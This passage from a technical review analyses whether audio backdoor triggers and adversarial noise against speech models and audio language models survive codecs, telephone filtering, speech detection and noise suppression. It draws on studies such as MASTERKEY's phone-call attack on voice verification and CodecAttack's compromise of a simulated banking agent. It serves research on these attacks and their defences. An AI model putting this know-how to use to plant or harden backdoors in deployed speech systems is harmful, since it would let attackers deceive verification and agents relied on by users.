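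Filtering may also remove only part of a trigger. Cai and colleagues' pitch attack raises the whole recording by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33, and adds a short high tone. To simulate a defender removing the tone, they tested the backdoored model on recordings with only the raised pitch. For ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 65.0% on ten words and from 96.6% to 70.6% on thirty. Benign accuracy was about 95% in both cases, so ordinary mistakes can account for only about five points of the remaining success rate. They did not report how a clean model handled the raised pitch, so some of the rest might come from raised pitch confusing any model.

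The same network reached 85.7% on ten words when Cai and colleagues trained it with raised pitch as the only trigger. Apparently the model relied less on pitch when the trigger also included the tone. Adding the tone therefore raises the success rate on unfiltered audio, but once a filter removes the tone, the remaining backdoor is weaker than one trained on pitch alone.

*Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) attacks speech-enhancement models, which clean up noisy speech. Its backdoor makes the model output silence when the input speech is already clean. The attacker doesn't have to add anything to the recording, so the trigger has no frequency range of its own. On a model called CMGAN, the attack success rate was 99.88% with a low-pass filter and 99.39% without one.

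A broken model might also produce silence, so the result needs the check from the previous section. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the filtered model silenced noisy recordings, which should not trigger the backdoor. They do report that its output on those recordings fell from 2.71 to 2.30 on PESQ, a standard score for speech quality. That is a noticeable loss, but the score is still much better than one would expect from a model that silenced most recordings, so the trigger probably survived. Zhou and colleagues do not give the filter's cutoff, so the result does not show how narrow the band can get before the trigger stops surviving.

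They also recorded 60 people's voices with a smartphone in a quiet room, sampling at 16,000 Hz, which captures only sound below 8,000 Hz. These recordings silenced one backdoored model every time and a second model 96.7% of the time, so this trigger does not need higher frequencies.

### Triggers outside the telephone band

The telephone band cuts at both ends, at about 300 and 3,400 Hz. The lower cut matters for triggers that resampling would never touch.

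Two attacks on speaker recognition change the phase of selected frequencies. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) introduced PhaseBack, which sets certain phases to a fixed value. StealthPhase (2025) replaces phases with a pattern copied from another recording. Xiong and colleagues compared both attacks with GDBack and reported the settings they used, so readers can work out which frequencies were changed.

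Both attacks split the sound into frequency components with a 512-sample transform. At a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, this gives 257 components, or bins, spaced 31.25 Hz apart from bin 0 (0 Hz) to bin 256 (8,000 Hz). PhaseBack changes bins 1 to 5 (31 to 156 Hz), and StealthPhase changes the highest 150, bins 107 to 256 (3,344 to 8,000 Hz). The telephone band contains none of PhaseBack's bins and only two of StealthPhase's, at 3,344 and 3,375 Hz.

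The table applies the same arithmetic to other triggers with known frequencies, including a constant 64 Hz tone that Zhou and colleagues used as a conventional trigger to compare with their own. Each entry shows what remains of the trigger after an ideal conversion or filter.

| Trigger | Frequencies | Sampled at 16,000 Hz | Sampled at 8,000 Hz | Telephone band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues' tone | 21,000 Hz | nothing | nothing | nothing |
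| Zhou and colleagues' comparison tone | 64 Hz | all | all | nothing |
| PhaseBack | 31–156 Hz | all | all | nothing |
| StealthPhase | 3,344–8,000 Hz | all | 21 of 150 bins below the limit | 2 of 150 bins |
| GDBack | centred on 4,000 Hz | all | lower half | lower edge |

Based on these figures, PhaseBack should survive a low-pass filter and conversion to 8,000 Hz, but not a phone call. A defender who tested only low-pass filters would miss the effect of a phone call. StealthPhase should lose almost all of its trigger when audio is limited to the telephone band.

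Both claims are predictions, because Xiong and colleagues tested PhaseBack and StealthPhase only on unprocessed recordings. On LibriSpeech, attack success rates were 91% to 99% for PhaseBack and 74% to 88% for StealthPhase. They cite the StealthPhase paper for the general point that filtering, resampling and compression can disrupt triggers and may also harm normal recognition, but give no figures from it.

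A test would be useful because a real telephone filter weakens sound outside the band gradually, and weakening a component does not change its phase. If a filter reduces a 150 Hz component to a tenth of its amplitude, what remains still carries the attacker's timing pattern. The pattern is lost only when the filter pushes the component below the noise or below what the model responds to. These attacks also split speech into short overlapping windows, which blurs the edges of the changed range, so StealthPhase probably reaches slightly further into the telephone band, beyond the bins it changes.

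RawNet3 clearly still responded to GDBack's trigger after a low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz, even though the trigger's delay peaks at 4,000 Hz, above the telephone band. Comparing only the peak with the filter's cutoff can therefore mislead. The delay tapers off below the peak, and the filter formula that Xiong and colleagues give implies about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz, 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz and 0.1 milliseconds at 300 Hz. The delay remaining below 3,400 Hz may have been enough to activate the backdoor, or a gentle filter may have let part of the peak through. Either could also help StealthPhase survive, though much less of its trigger lies inside the band. The GDBack test can't show whether PhaseBack would survive band-limiting, because PhaseBack's trigger is at low frequencies, which a low-pass filter doesn't remove.

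### A voice in the telephone band

Krčo and colleagues tested a trigger in the full telephone band, Judi Dench's voice. The filter cut its attack success rate on Whisper from 90.2% to 53.2%. Moderate reverberation, which smears sound in time but keeps all its frequencies, only lowered the rate to 83.5%.

The standard deviation of 49.0 points across the three copies of the model shows how close one of them came to not responding at all. Three percentages that average 53.2 add up to 159.6, and they are most spread out at 0, 59.6 and 100. Their standard deviation is then

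√{[(0 − 53.2)² + (59.6 − 53.2)² + (100 − 53.2)²] / 2} = 50.3

where the division by two instead of three is the usual correction for a small sample. The reported 49.0 is just below this maximum. If the weakest copy had responded to 10% of the clips, the standard deviation could not have been higher than 45.1.

A value of 49.0 is possible only if the weakest copy responded to at most four of the 190 test clips (about 2%), the middle one to between 57% and 63%, and the strongest to at least 96%.

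For unprocessed clips, where the standard deviation was 14.3 points, the same calculation gives about 74% for the weakest copy and above 96% for the other two. So whichever copy nearly stopped responding in the telephone band had responded to roughly three quarters of the clips or more without the filter, which means it had learned the backdoor properly and the filter disabled it.

The copies shared the first stage of training, which taught the model to tell speakers apart. They differed in the random choices of the second stage, including which clips of the target went into the poisoned data and the order of the examples. These choices may have determined how much each copy relied on cues outside the telephone band, but Krčo and colleagues did not look into this.

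Krčo and colleagues report no word error rate for filtered speech, so it is unclear whether the copy that stopped responding transcribed her correctly again or produced some other wrong text. The telephone test also covered only this target. For four other actors, the backdoor responded to between 49.9% and 67.7% of clips even without a filter, so the response rate had less room to fall.

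## Do triggers survive MP3, Opus and telephone codecs?

Most recordings pass through at least one lossy codec before they reach a speech model. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that messaging apps convert voice notes to Opus, internet calls use Opus or G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. Many codecs cut off high frequencies, which affects triggers in the same way as resampling. They also discard detail in the frequencies they keep. They discard more at lower bitrates (fewer bits per second), and codecs with different designs discard different details.

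There is little direct evidence on whether triggers survive codecs. One team sent a backdoor trigger over a real phone call, with considerable success, but there is no known published test of a backdoored speech model under MP3, AAC, Opus or AMR at a range of bitrates. The best substitutes are predictions based on how codecs work and experiments with adversarial noise, which fools a model without a backdoor.

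### Perceptual codecs

Speech sampled at 16,000 Hz with 16 bits per sample takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps). An MP3 at 24 kbps uses less than a tenth of that. MP3, AAC and the music mode of Opus are perceptual codecs, which use fewer bits for sounds that people are unlikely to hear.

An MP3 encoder cuts the recording into short overlapping blocks and converts each into 576 frequency components. It then estimates how much error a listener would not notice in each part of the spectrum. This depends largely on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies and just before and after it. Where masking is strong, the encoder rounds the components coarsely to save bits.

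Suppose a quiet trigger adds a component of strength 3 next to a loud vowel. If the encoder rounds to multiples of 4, the component becomes 4, and the trigger survives slightly altered. If it rounds to multiples of 10, the component becomes 0. The same encoder might round to multiples of 4 at 192 kbps and multiples of 10 at 32 kbps, so whether a trigger survives MP3 depends on the bitrate.

AAC works in much the same way, with up to 1,024 components per block. Opus's music mode, by contrast, always sends the total energy of each frequency band. If no bits remain for the detail within a band, the decoder fills it with noise or a copy of lower frequencies. A trigger that adds a lot of energy to one band could therefore still show up as extra energy there after its waveform is lost.

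Perceptual codecs also drop the highest frequencies. LAME, a widely used MP3 encoder, by default removes everything above roughly 17,000 Hz at 128 kbps, and Opus carries nothing above 20,000 Hz at any bitrate. The 21,000 Hz tone that Koffas and colleagues used would not survive an Opus call even if the rest of the system sampled audio at 48,000 Hz.

### Speech codecs

Mobile phone networks use codecs built around a model of the human voice. The vocal folds produce a buzz, or the breath a hiss, and the throat and mouth shape it by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. AMR, long the standard codec for mobile calls, represents this shaping with a filter that predicts each sample from the ten before it:

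ŝ[n] = a₁s[n−1] + a₂s[n−2] + … + a₁₀s[n−10]

The encoder sends new weights a₁ to a₁₀ for every 20 milliseconds of speech. The prediction is never exact, and the remaining error corresponds roughly to the buzz or hiss. The encoder approximates this error by repeating the previous stretch at the speaker's pitch and adding a few pulses. At AMR's highest bitrate, the encoder uses ten pulses for every 5 milliseconds, and at the lowest only two. It tries different combinations and sends one that brings the decoded sound close to the original.

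A speech codec therefore sends the nearest imitation of a non-speech sound that its filter and pulses allow, rather than deleting the sound. A click may come through fairly well, because a few pulses can represent a short burst. Birdsong over speech is harder to reproduce, because the codec can represent only one pitch at a time and the mixture has two sources.

Opus has a similar speech mode for frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and for speech with a wider range it can encode the higher frequencies with its music mode. EVS, a newer mobile codec, switches between a speech model and a perceptual codec depending on the input, so a loud enough trigger could change which one encodes it.

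Phone codecs can also stop sending audio during pauses to save capacity. The receiving phone then fills the gap with artificial background noise, which replaces any trigger in the pause.

### G.711

G.711, the old landline codec, uses no model of speech or hearing. It takes 8,000 samples per second and stores each in 8 bits, which gives 64 kbps. To make the most of 8 bits, it spaces its levels closely for quiet samples and widely for loud ones. The version used in North America and Japan, called mu-law, follows this curve:

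F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln 256

where x is the sample on a scale from −1 to 1 and sgn(x) is its sign.

Take a sample of 0.02, or 2% of the maximum. The formula gives ln 6.1 / ln 256 = 0.326. With 127 levels on each side of zero, this is level 41.4, which the encoder rounds to 41. The decoder reverses the formula and gets

(256^(41/127) − 1) / 255 = 0.0196

which is 2% too low. With 127 evenly spaced levels, the nearest available value would have been 0.0236, an error of 18%. (The actual standard approximates the curve with straight segments, so its values differ slightly.)

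If a quiet trigger lowers this sample from 0.02 to 0.0199, the encoder still sends level 41 and the change disappears. Other samples lie closer to a boundary, where the same change moves them to the next level. Over a whole recording, rounding therefore leaves the trigger in place and adds noise roughly 37 decibels below the speech. Xiong and colleagues' trigger, GDBack, still worked with louder noise, only 20 decibels below the speech, so the rounding in G.711 should stop few triggers.

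The telephone's narrow frequency band is a bigger obstacle. Krčo and colleagues found that a telephone-band filter alone can greatly weaken a backdoor that responds to a voice.

### Neural codecs and the range of bitrates

Neural codecs replace these hand-designed methods with trained networks. In EnCodec, which Meta released in 2022, one network turns the sound into a short series of vectors. The codec replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists and sends the index numbers of those entries, from which a second network reconstructs the sound. A trigger survives only if it changes which entries the codec chooses, and only to the extent that the second network can reproduce it.

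The table gives each codec's frequency range, based on its standard or, for EnCodec, its published 24,000 Hz model. The AAC and MP3 limits are the highest frequencies that encoders typically keep at high bitrates.

| Codec | Highest frequency | Bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 | about 3,400 Hz on phone networks | 64 kbps |
| AMR | about 3,400 Hz | 4.75–12.2 kbps |
| AMR-WB (wideband) | 7,000 Hz | 6.6–23.85 kbps |
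| EVS | up to 20,000 Hz | 5.9–128 kbps |
| Opus | 4,000–20,000 Hz | 6–510 kbps |
| MP3 | about 20,000 Hz | 8–320 kbps |
| AAC | about 20,000 Hz | commonly 64–256 kbps |
| EnCodec | 12,000 Hz | 1.5–24 kbps |

The Opus standard suggests 16 to 20 kbps for speech up to 8,000 Hz and 28 to 40 kbps for speech over the full frequency range. These are the bitrates that matter most for voice calls, and they are much lower than the ones people use for music.

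### Which triggers should survive

Triggers hidden under louder sounds seem the most likely to be removed, because perceptual codecs save bits on masked sound. The quiet triggers of Zhang and colleagues, which stay below the background noise, could be vulnerable. The outcome is less clear for the pitch attack by Cai and colleagues, which raises the pitch of the speech and hides a short high tone under it. A codec may discard the tone if the speech masks it well, but will probably preserve it if listeners can still hear it, because the codec's model of hearing should then classify it as audible.

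Speech codecs probably distort sounds that are unlike speech, such as birdsong, particularly at low bitrates. A distorted birdsong trigger may still work, because the model only has to distinguish it from ordinary speech, and distorted birdsong could be quite distinctive. However, a model trained on clean birdsong may not have learned to respond to the distorted version.

Triggers that change the speech itself should survive better, because any usable codec has to preserve speaking rate, the rise and fall of loudness, and most of what makes a voice recognisable. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used speech slowed to 0.8 times its normal speed as a trigger, and tested it with a low-pass filter but not a codec. With the filter, the attack success rate was 99.14% when slowing also lowered the pitch and 99.02% when the pitch stayed the same. Benign accuracy was 66.82% and 80.94%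 respectively, so the trigger accounts for at least 66 and 80 percentage points of those success rates.

It is harder to predict whether phase triggers survive. MP3 and the speech codecs are designed to reproduce the waveform, so they roughly preserve timing where they have enough bits. They lose it where the decoder fills in noise or copies another part of the spectrum. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that a trigger can tolerate some loss of timing. When they reduced GDBack's delay to 80% of its trained strength, the attack success rate was still 94.4%, but it fell to 67.9% at 60% strength and 16.6% at 40%. However, a codec would weaken the delay less evenly, and the narrowband codecs remove the upper half of this trigger.

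Codecs can also shift the audio in time. MP3 encoding and decoding typically add about 1,100 samples of silence at the start unless the software removes them. At 16,000 Hz, that is 69 milliseconds, nearly twice the 37.5 milliseconds of padding that serves as the trigger in PaddingBack. The added silence could move the trigger out of place or, if the model responds to silence at the start, activate the backdoor on ordinary files. The shift should not be a problem for GDBack, which had an attack success rate of 99.8% after a shift of 80 milliseconds.

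### A trigger over a real phone call

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked speaker verification, which banks use to check that callers are who they claim to be. The system stores a numerical summary of each customer's voice and compares the caller's voice with it. The trigger was a sentence about three seconds long, spoken in a synthetic voice designed to resemble many people's voices. The poisoned models learned to accept it as a match for almost anyone.

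Guo and colleagues tested six models with 310 people who had registered their voices but were not in the training data. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity score was above 0.75. When they fed the trigger directly to the models, it passed as 72% to 100% of these people, depending on the model, and about 83% on average.

For the telephone test, the researchers called one phone from another, played the trigger into the calling phone's microphone and gave the models the audio received on the other phone. The sound went through a loudspeaker, a microphone, the phones' processing and the network. The researchers do not name the network's codec.

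Guo and colleagues also compared poisoning the training data with the unmodified trigger and with a version made to resemble a phone call, with added noise 6 decibels below the trigger, a band of 300 to 3,400 Hz and only 6 bits per sample. With the unmodified trigger, the attack was notably less successful by phone than with direct input, but the simulated version left little difference between the two. For the simulated version, they report a success rate of 80% across all six models. They also describe the average as over 60% and do not explain how the two figures relate.

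The trigger survived the phone call, but the call changed it enough that models trained on the clean version often failed to respond. The simulation was close enough to the real call, although it contained no model of the vocal tract. The result fits the prediction for speech codecs, since the trigger was itself speech and the codec presumably had no particular trouble with it. It is much weaker evidence about clicks or birdsong.

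The backdoor accounts for only part of the 80%. Two of the six models accepted the trigger for 52.2% and 64.1% of the registered people before any poisoning, because some models have trouble rejecting a voice close to everyone's. Poisoning raised those two rates by only about 35 and 15 points on direct input. The average across all six models before poisoning was about 20%. Guo and colleagues give no telephone results for the clean models, so the backdoor's contribution over the phone is unknown, but it would be about 60 points if the clean average stayed the same.

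They also do not report what happened when an impostor called without the trigger. A few such calls would have settled whether the models in the simulated version had learned to treat telephone sound itself as part of the trigger. The models might have done so because the poisoned recordings had telephone sound and the ordinary training recordings did not. The good results on direct input are evidence against this, provided that the trigger there was unprocessed, as the design of the attack implies.

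Guo and colleagues don't say how many phone calls they made. One received recording can be compared with all 310 registered voices, so a success rate of 80% could come from a single call. A call with a poor connection or another codec might have given a different result.

### Claims about compression without a codec test

Several attacks seem suited to surviving compression, but their published tests do not include it. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use slow changes in loudness or frequency as triggers and call them highly resilient to compression. One trigger makes the loudness rise and fall three times over the recording, between 0.3 and 2 times the original level. The claim is plausible, because a codec that flattened such changes would make speech sound wrong. But they did not test any codec. Their experiments cover model repair, detection and playback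 over a loudspeaker, where average success was 81% to 83%.

In *Bloodroot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) chose a trigger for its durability. They used the inaudible watermark that AudioSeal adds to audio so that its owner can identify it later. AudioSeal's designers wanted the watermark to remain detectable after compression, but a backdoored model may not still respond to it, because the model may rely on a different part of the watermark than AudioSeal's detector does.

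Chen and colleagues tested the triggers with a 3,800 Hz low-pass filter on a model that distinguishes ten spoken words. The filter cut the attack success rate of the ordinary watermark, at five times its usual strength, from 95.09% to 44.58%. For a version adapted for the attack, the rate fell from 93.85% to 53.49%. For an ultrasonic trigger, it fell from 97.26% to 1.28%, as expected.

Triggers that change the speech itself did surprisingly badly. The pitch attack with the hidden tone fell from 92.62% to 9.52%, and JingleBack, which applies stylistic effects to the voice, fell from 90.52% to 5.14%. A filter at 3,800 Hz cannot undo a change of pitch, so either the model had relied mainly on the upper frequencies, or the filter had impaired the model so much that it could no longer respond. Chen and colleagues do not report benign accuracy with the filter, so it is unclear which. AMR and G.711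 cut off speech at a similar frequency or lower, and would probably impair the same model at least as much.

The closest direct evidence broken down by compression method comes from images. *Compression Resistant Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Network* reports that image compression can disable ordinary backdoors, but an attack trained to withstand it had success rates of 98.77% with JPEG, 97.69% with JPEG2000 and 98.93% with WebP. Training with one compression method also helped against methods the model had not encountered. Something similar may well be possible with audio, but JPEG rounds patterns of brightness and colour, and has no equivalent of a vocal-tract model or a telephone band. For audio, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor around compression itself in *CBA*, rather than a trigger that has to survive it.

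### Adversarial noise is a different kind of attack

Researchers have tested codecs much more thoroughly on adversarial noise than on backdoor triggers. An attacker calculates adversarial noise to exploit a particular model's existing weaknesses, often for a particular recording, whereas a model learns to respond to a backdoor trigger by training on many poisoned examples.

Learned triggers are often, but not always, sturdier, perhaps because the model has encountered them in many different recordings. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoored audio by two opposite signs: some triggered recordings keep the attacker's label through distortion that destroys the speech, while others lose it after mild distortion that leaves the speech intact. The detector worked well on seven attacks. GDBack showed some of both behaviours, since it tolerated strong noise but almost never worked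 when centred 500 Hz away from its trained frequency.

So a codec's effect on adversarial noise may not predict its effect on a trigger. The experiments are most useful for showing which parts of a signal survive at which bitrates.

### The 2020 MP3 experiment

Because MP3 discards sounds that people cannot hear, researchers hoped it would also discard adversarial noise. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) tested this on a speech recogniser in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They measured the character error rate, which counts errors in letters rather than words.

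A recogniser trained on uncompressed audio had an error rate of 17.8% on the original recordings. Adversarial noise added directly to the model's features raised it to 70.5%. Turning those features back into sound reduced it to 62.2%, and compressing that sound to a 24 kbps MP3 reduced it to 57.4%. Andronic and colleagues report the total reduction as 18.58% relative to the 70.5% rate, but most of it came from the conversion back to sound. MP3 compression itself lowered the error rate by 4.8 points, and by 5 to 7 points with three other recognisers.

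MP3 compression had the opposite effect on speech with ordinary noise, raising the error rate from 32.7% to 51.2% when white noise was 10 decibels below the speech. Even with very little noise, it added 7 to 10 points. The codec evidently harmed the speech too, so it probably disrupted the adversarial noise more than the small net improvement on adversarial audio suggests. Still, the transcripts of the compressed adversarial audio remained far worse than the originals, and 24 kbps is a very low bitrate for MP3.

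An audible trigger, such as a siren or a click, is in some ways more like the ordinary noise in this experiment. It is not a finely calculated pattern, and MP3 is normally meant to preserve it.

Later work showed that adversarial audio can withstand compression. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) used such audio to keep automatic speech recognisers from solving spoken puzzles meant for humans. Compressing the audio with MP3, AAC, Speex or Opus did not help the recognisers much, though MP3 helped the most. But the audio only had to cause errors, which is easier than making the recognisers output a chosen sentence, and compression can itself cause some errors.

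### CodecAttack and the bitrates of Opus

In May 2026, Roh and colleagues presented CodecAttack, which makes language models that take audio input produce a chosen sentence or label. Their main comparison was between noise that could change the waveform freely and noise limited to changes that EnCodec's decoder can produce. They prepared both for Opus compression and made them equally loud.

On requests to a simulated banking agent that used the model Qwen2-Audio, the EnCodec-based noise succeeded 80% of the time after Opus compression at 64 kbps and 88% at 128 kbps, compared with 24% and 26% for the ordinary noise. Results were similar for MP3, which was not used to prepare the noise. The EnCodec-based noise succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, and the ordinary noise 22% to 24%. After AAC compression, the success rates were only 2% and 0%.

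The next table shows the EnCodec-based attack on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Each figure is the percentage of recordings for which the model produced the attacker's text.

| Task | No codec | Opus 16 kbps | Opus 24 | Opus 32 | Opus 64 | Opus 128 | MP3 64 | AAC 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking agent | 82.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Job interview, English | 84.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
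| Detecting AI-made music | 95.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Music copyright check | 100.0 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 55.6 |

Opus has little effect on the attack at 64 kbps and above. Most of the loss occurs between 16 and 32 kbps, where Opus carries much ordinary speech. In the banking task, the attack keeps 93% of its original success at 64 kbps but only 44% at 16 kbps. A test at 128 kbps would therefore greatly overestimate how well the attack survives a voice call. Opus may also switch from its speech mode to its music mode as the bitrate rises, so bitrate alone may not explain the whole difference.

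The banking results are particularly convincing because a model is unlikely to produce a specific PIN or policy sentence by accident. An accidental match is more plausible for the music labels. But in a separate test on AI-made music, noise that Roh and colleagues had not prepared for compression produced the target label every time without a codec and never at 32 kbps or below, so low-bitrate compression alone evidently did not produce the label in that test.

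They attribute this mostly to frequency. The EnCodec-based noise had 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary noise. Within the same frequency range, Opus affected both kinds of noise similarly. They compared the shape of the noise before and after compression at 16 kbps, on a scale where 1 means an identical shape and 0 means no resemblance. Both kinds scored about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4,000 Hz.

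These figures apply to triggers better than the success rates do, because they describe the codec rather than the model's response. StealthPhase's high-frequency trigger is mostly at frequencies where Opus at 16 kbps preserves little of the waveform's shape. PhaseBack's low-frequency trigger is better placed to survive Opus, but not a phone call.

The comparison is limited, however, because many backdoor triggers are much quieter than the noise used in the Qwen2-Audio test. That noise was only about 5.8 decibels below the recording it was added to, or roughly a quarter of its power. A trigger at the same frequencies but much quieter than the speech would be easier for the codec to round away, and might not survive even at bitrates where CodecAttack succeeds.

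## Do speech detection and noise suppression remove triggers?

Voice activity detection and noise suppression are designed to remove sounds other than speech, and many triggers are such sounds. Resampling and compression remove triggers only as a side effect. Voice activity detection drops whole stretches of audio, so it can remove a trigger that comes before or after the speech but not one that overlaps it. Noise suppression turns down individual frequency bands, so it can weaken a trigger that overlaps the speech. Researchers have tested voice activity detection directly on a backdoored recogniser, but most of the evidence on noise suppression comes from substitutes for the software used in real calls.

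### How speech detection cuts a recording

A voice activity detector divides the audio into short chunks and scores how likely each one is to contain speech. Chunks that score above a threshold count as speech. Simple detectors base the score on loudness or pitch. Silero VAD, a widely used neural detector, can work on chunks of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds at a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz.

Cutting strictly by score would damage words, because an "s" resembles noise and a brief silence precedes a "t". Most software therefore smooths the result. At its default settings, Silero's standard routine discards bursts of speech shorter than 250 milliseconds, keeps pauses shorter than 100 milliseconds, and keeps an extra 30 milliseconds on each side of the speech. OpenAI's basic mode keeps 300 milliseconds of audio before the detected start of speech.

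The margin of audio that a speech detector keeps around speech can also preserve a trigger. If a 50-millisecond finger snap ends 20 milliseconds before the first word, a 30-millisecond margin keeps the last 10 milliseconds of the snap, and a 300-millisecond margin keeps all of it. If the snap ends half a second before the first word, both margins are too short to keep any of it.

A speech detector keeps or drops each chunk of audio whole, so a dog bark used as a trigger passes at full strength if it occurs during a word. A bark in a pause may be removed, depending on the software. Some programs trim only the ends of a recording, while others cut every pause and join the remaining pieces.

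### Everyday sounds before and after speech

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta tested speech detection against a backdoor in Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of the recogniser. They imagined a robotics laboratory where people give spoken orders to a vehicle. Seven people each recorded 100 phrases. The researchers trained the model further on these recordings and on copies with added background noise. To poison a recording, they joined an everyday sound to its start or end and added a command to its transcript. The sounds were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm sounding two or three times. They lasted from well under half a second to almost three seconds. The commands ranged from "Reboot" to "Move forward and stop".

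The researchers trained 500 models, five for each combination of sound, command and poisoning rate, using four poisoning rates. With 5% of the training data poisoned, attack success averaged about 90% for every sound, whether it was played before or after speech. The word error rate on ordinary recordings changed by less than half a percentage point. The hydraulic lift sound barely reached 60% when played without speech, perhaps because it resembled the industrial noise in the training data.

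They then put Silero VAD in front of five of the backdoored models, each with a different sound and command. Their software turned the volume down, deleted every chunk that scored below a threshold, joined the rest and restored the volume. Turning the volume down helped because it lowered the scores of other sounds but barely changed those of speech.

This almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift at all three thresholds tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The car horn and the reversing alarms were harder to remove when they came after speech or sounded over background chatter. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. Raising the threshold lowered the success rate in every experiment.

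Bartolini and colleagues suggest that the order of horn and speech matters because Silero's score for a chunk also depends on the chunks before it. The start of a car horn may therefore still score as speech after a long sentence, whereas a horn before the sentence has no earlier speech to raise its score. Background chatter is different because it contains voices, which a speech detector is designed to keep.

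The defence also removed some speech. The word error rate rose from 1% to 4% at the settings the researchers recommend, which include a threshold of 0.7, and to as much as 9.5% at the most aggressive settings. The recogniser still worked, so the lower attack success rates reflect the removal of triggers. The researchers report these rates only as averages over several settings, so the attack success rate at the recommended settings is unclear.

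Their software deleted individual chunks and, as they describe it, left no margin around the speech. A service that keeps margins would probably lose fewer words, but it would also leave more of any trigger near the speech.

### Triggers that speech detection leaves in place

Krčo and colleagues say this defence works because the triggers are unrelated to speech. Their own trigger is a person's voice, so a speech detector would not cut it. The spoken trigger that Guo and colleagues sent over the phone should also survive.

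Lin, Yu and colleagues (*Hidden in the Noise*, 2025) put backdoors into three language models that take audio input. Some of their triggers changed the accent, emotion or speed of the speech, and others added background noise. Emotion and speed triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time even with only 3% of the training data poisoned, and noise triggers averaged 88.7%. All of these triggers are present while someone is talking, so dropping the silent chunks should leave enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. The trigger of Lan and colleagues, which works at any position, often overlaps with the words too.

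A trigger made of several sounds is more fragile. Yun and colleagues trained a speech model to respond to a beep followed by a bark. In that order, the two sounds raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 81.9%. The rate was 12.5% with the order reversed, 11.9% with the beep alone, and 14.9% with the bark alone. If one sound fell in a pause and the speech detector cut it, the backdoor would probably stay inactive.

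### Padding and silence trimming

PaddingBack's trigger is 600 samples (37.5 milliseconds) of padding at the end of the recording. *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested one version that adds zeros and another that copies the beginning of the recording to the end. On two speaker-recognition models and two datasets, attack success rates were between 98.8% and 99.9%. Padding of 400 to 800 samples also worked well.

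Ye and colleagues report that the attack resists voice activity detection, but they tested whether two detectors, one of them Silero, flagged the padding. Neither did, which is unsurprising because a speech detector is not designed to treat a little extra silence as suspicious. They did not trim the recordings and measure the attack success rate again, so the test does not show whether the trigger survives in a system that cuts silence. Bartolini and colleagues also point out that Ye and colleagues give no detector settings.

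Trimming should usually remove padding made of zeros. Suppose the software keeps 30 milliseconds after the last word. If the original recording ended with at least that much silence, trimming removes all the padding, and the files with and without the trigger become identical. If it ended with only 10 milliseconds of silence, 20 milliseconds of padding would remain, less than the shortest padding tested (25 milliseconds). If the software keeps 300 milliseconds instead, the whole trigger could survive. The effect on copied padding is harder to predict because that padding may contain a fragment of speech.

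A front end that pads recordings to a fixed length would hide the zeros without trimming anything. Whisper's front end pads short recordings with zeros, so adding 600 zeros to the end of one leaves the model's input exactly the same, and no model behind this front end could respond to the trigger.

Speech detection might even create the trigger. Some software replaces non-speech with digital silence and keeps the recording's length. Ordinary recordings would then end in zeros, as the poisoned ones did, and might activate the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this, but measuring how often the model assigns the target label to untriggered recordings after processing would reveal it.

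### Noise suppression as a set of gains

Noise suppression splits each short frame into frequency bands and multiplies each band by a gain between 0 and 1. The classic rule is the Wiener gain,

G = S / (S + N)

where S is the power of the speech in the band and N the power of the noise. Suppose a trigger tone falls in a band where its power is 9 and the power of the speech is 1. The gain is 1/10, which reduces the tone to a tenth of its amplitude, or by 20 decibels. In another band, where the speech has a power of 9 and the noise a power of 1, the gain is 0.9 and little changes.

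The gain reduces speech and noise in the same band equally, so the tone in the first band is still nine times as powerful as the speech. This kind of suppression works because speech and noise are often strongest in different bands or at different moments, so it is much less effective against a trigger that shares its bands with loud speech.

Very quiet triggers can survive noise suppression during speech. Lan and colleagues typically set theirs 30 decibels below the speech, or a thousandth of its power. If that ratio held in a particular band, the gain would be 0.999 and the trigger would pass almost unchanged. Between words, the gain would be much lower. Losing those parts of the trigger might weaken the attack, since its success rate began to fall when the trigger was made quieter than 30 decibels below the speech.

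Many noise suppressors use gains to change the strength of each frequency but keep its original phase when they rebuild the waveform. Triggers that delay some frequencies, such as GDBack, should therefore survive wherever the suppressor keeps enough of the speech. This is less certain for neural suppressors that generate a new waveform.

### Why a tone may disappear and a bark may pass

A suppressor cannot measure speech and noise separately. It measures the total power P in a band and subtracts an estimate of the noise, N̂, based on earlier frames:

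G = 1 − N̂ / P

A simple version updates the estimate every 10 milliseconds by combining 98% of the old value with 2% of the current power. Suppose the background power in a band is 1, and a sound then raises the total to 100. While the sound continues and nobody speaks, the values are:

| Time since the sound began | Noise estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.0 | 0.99 |
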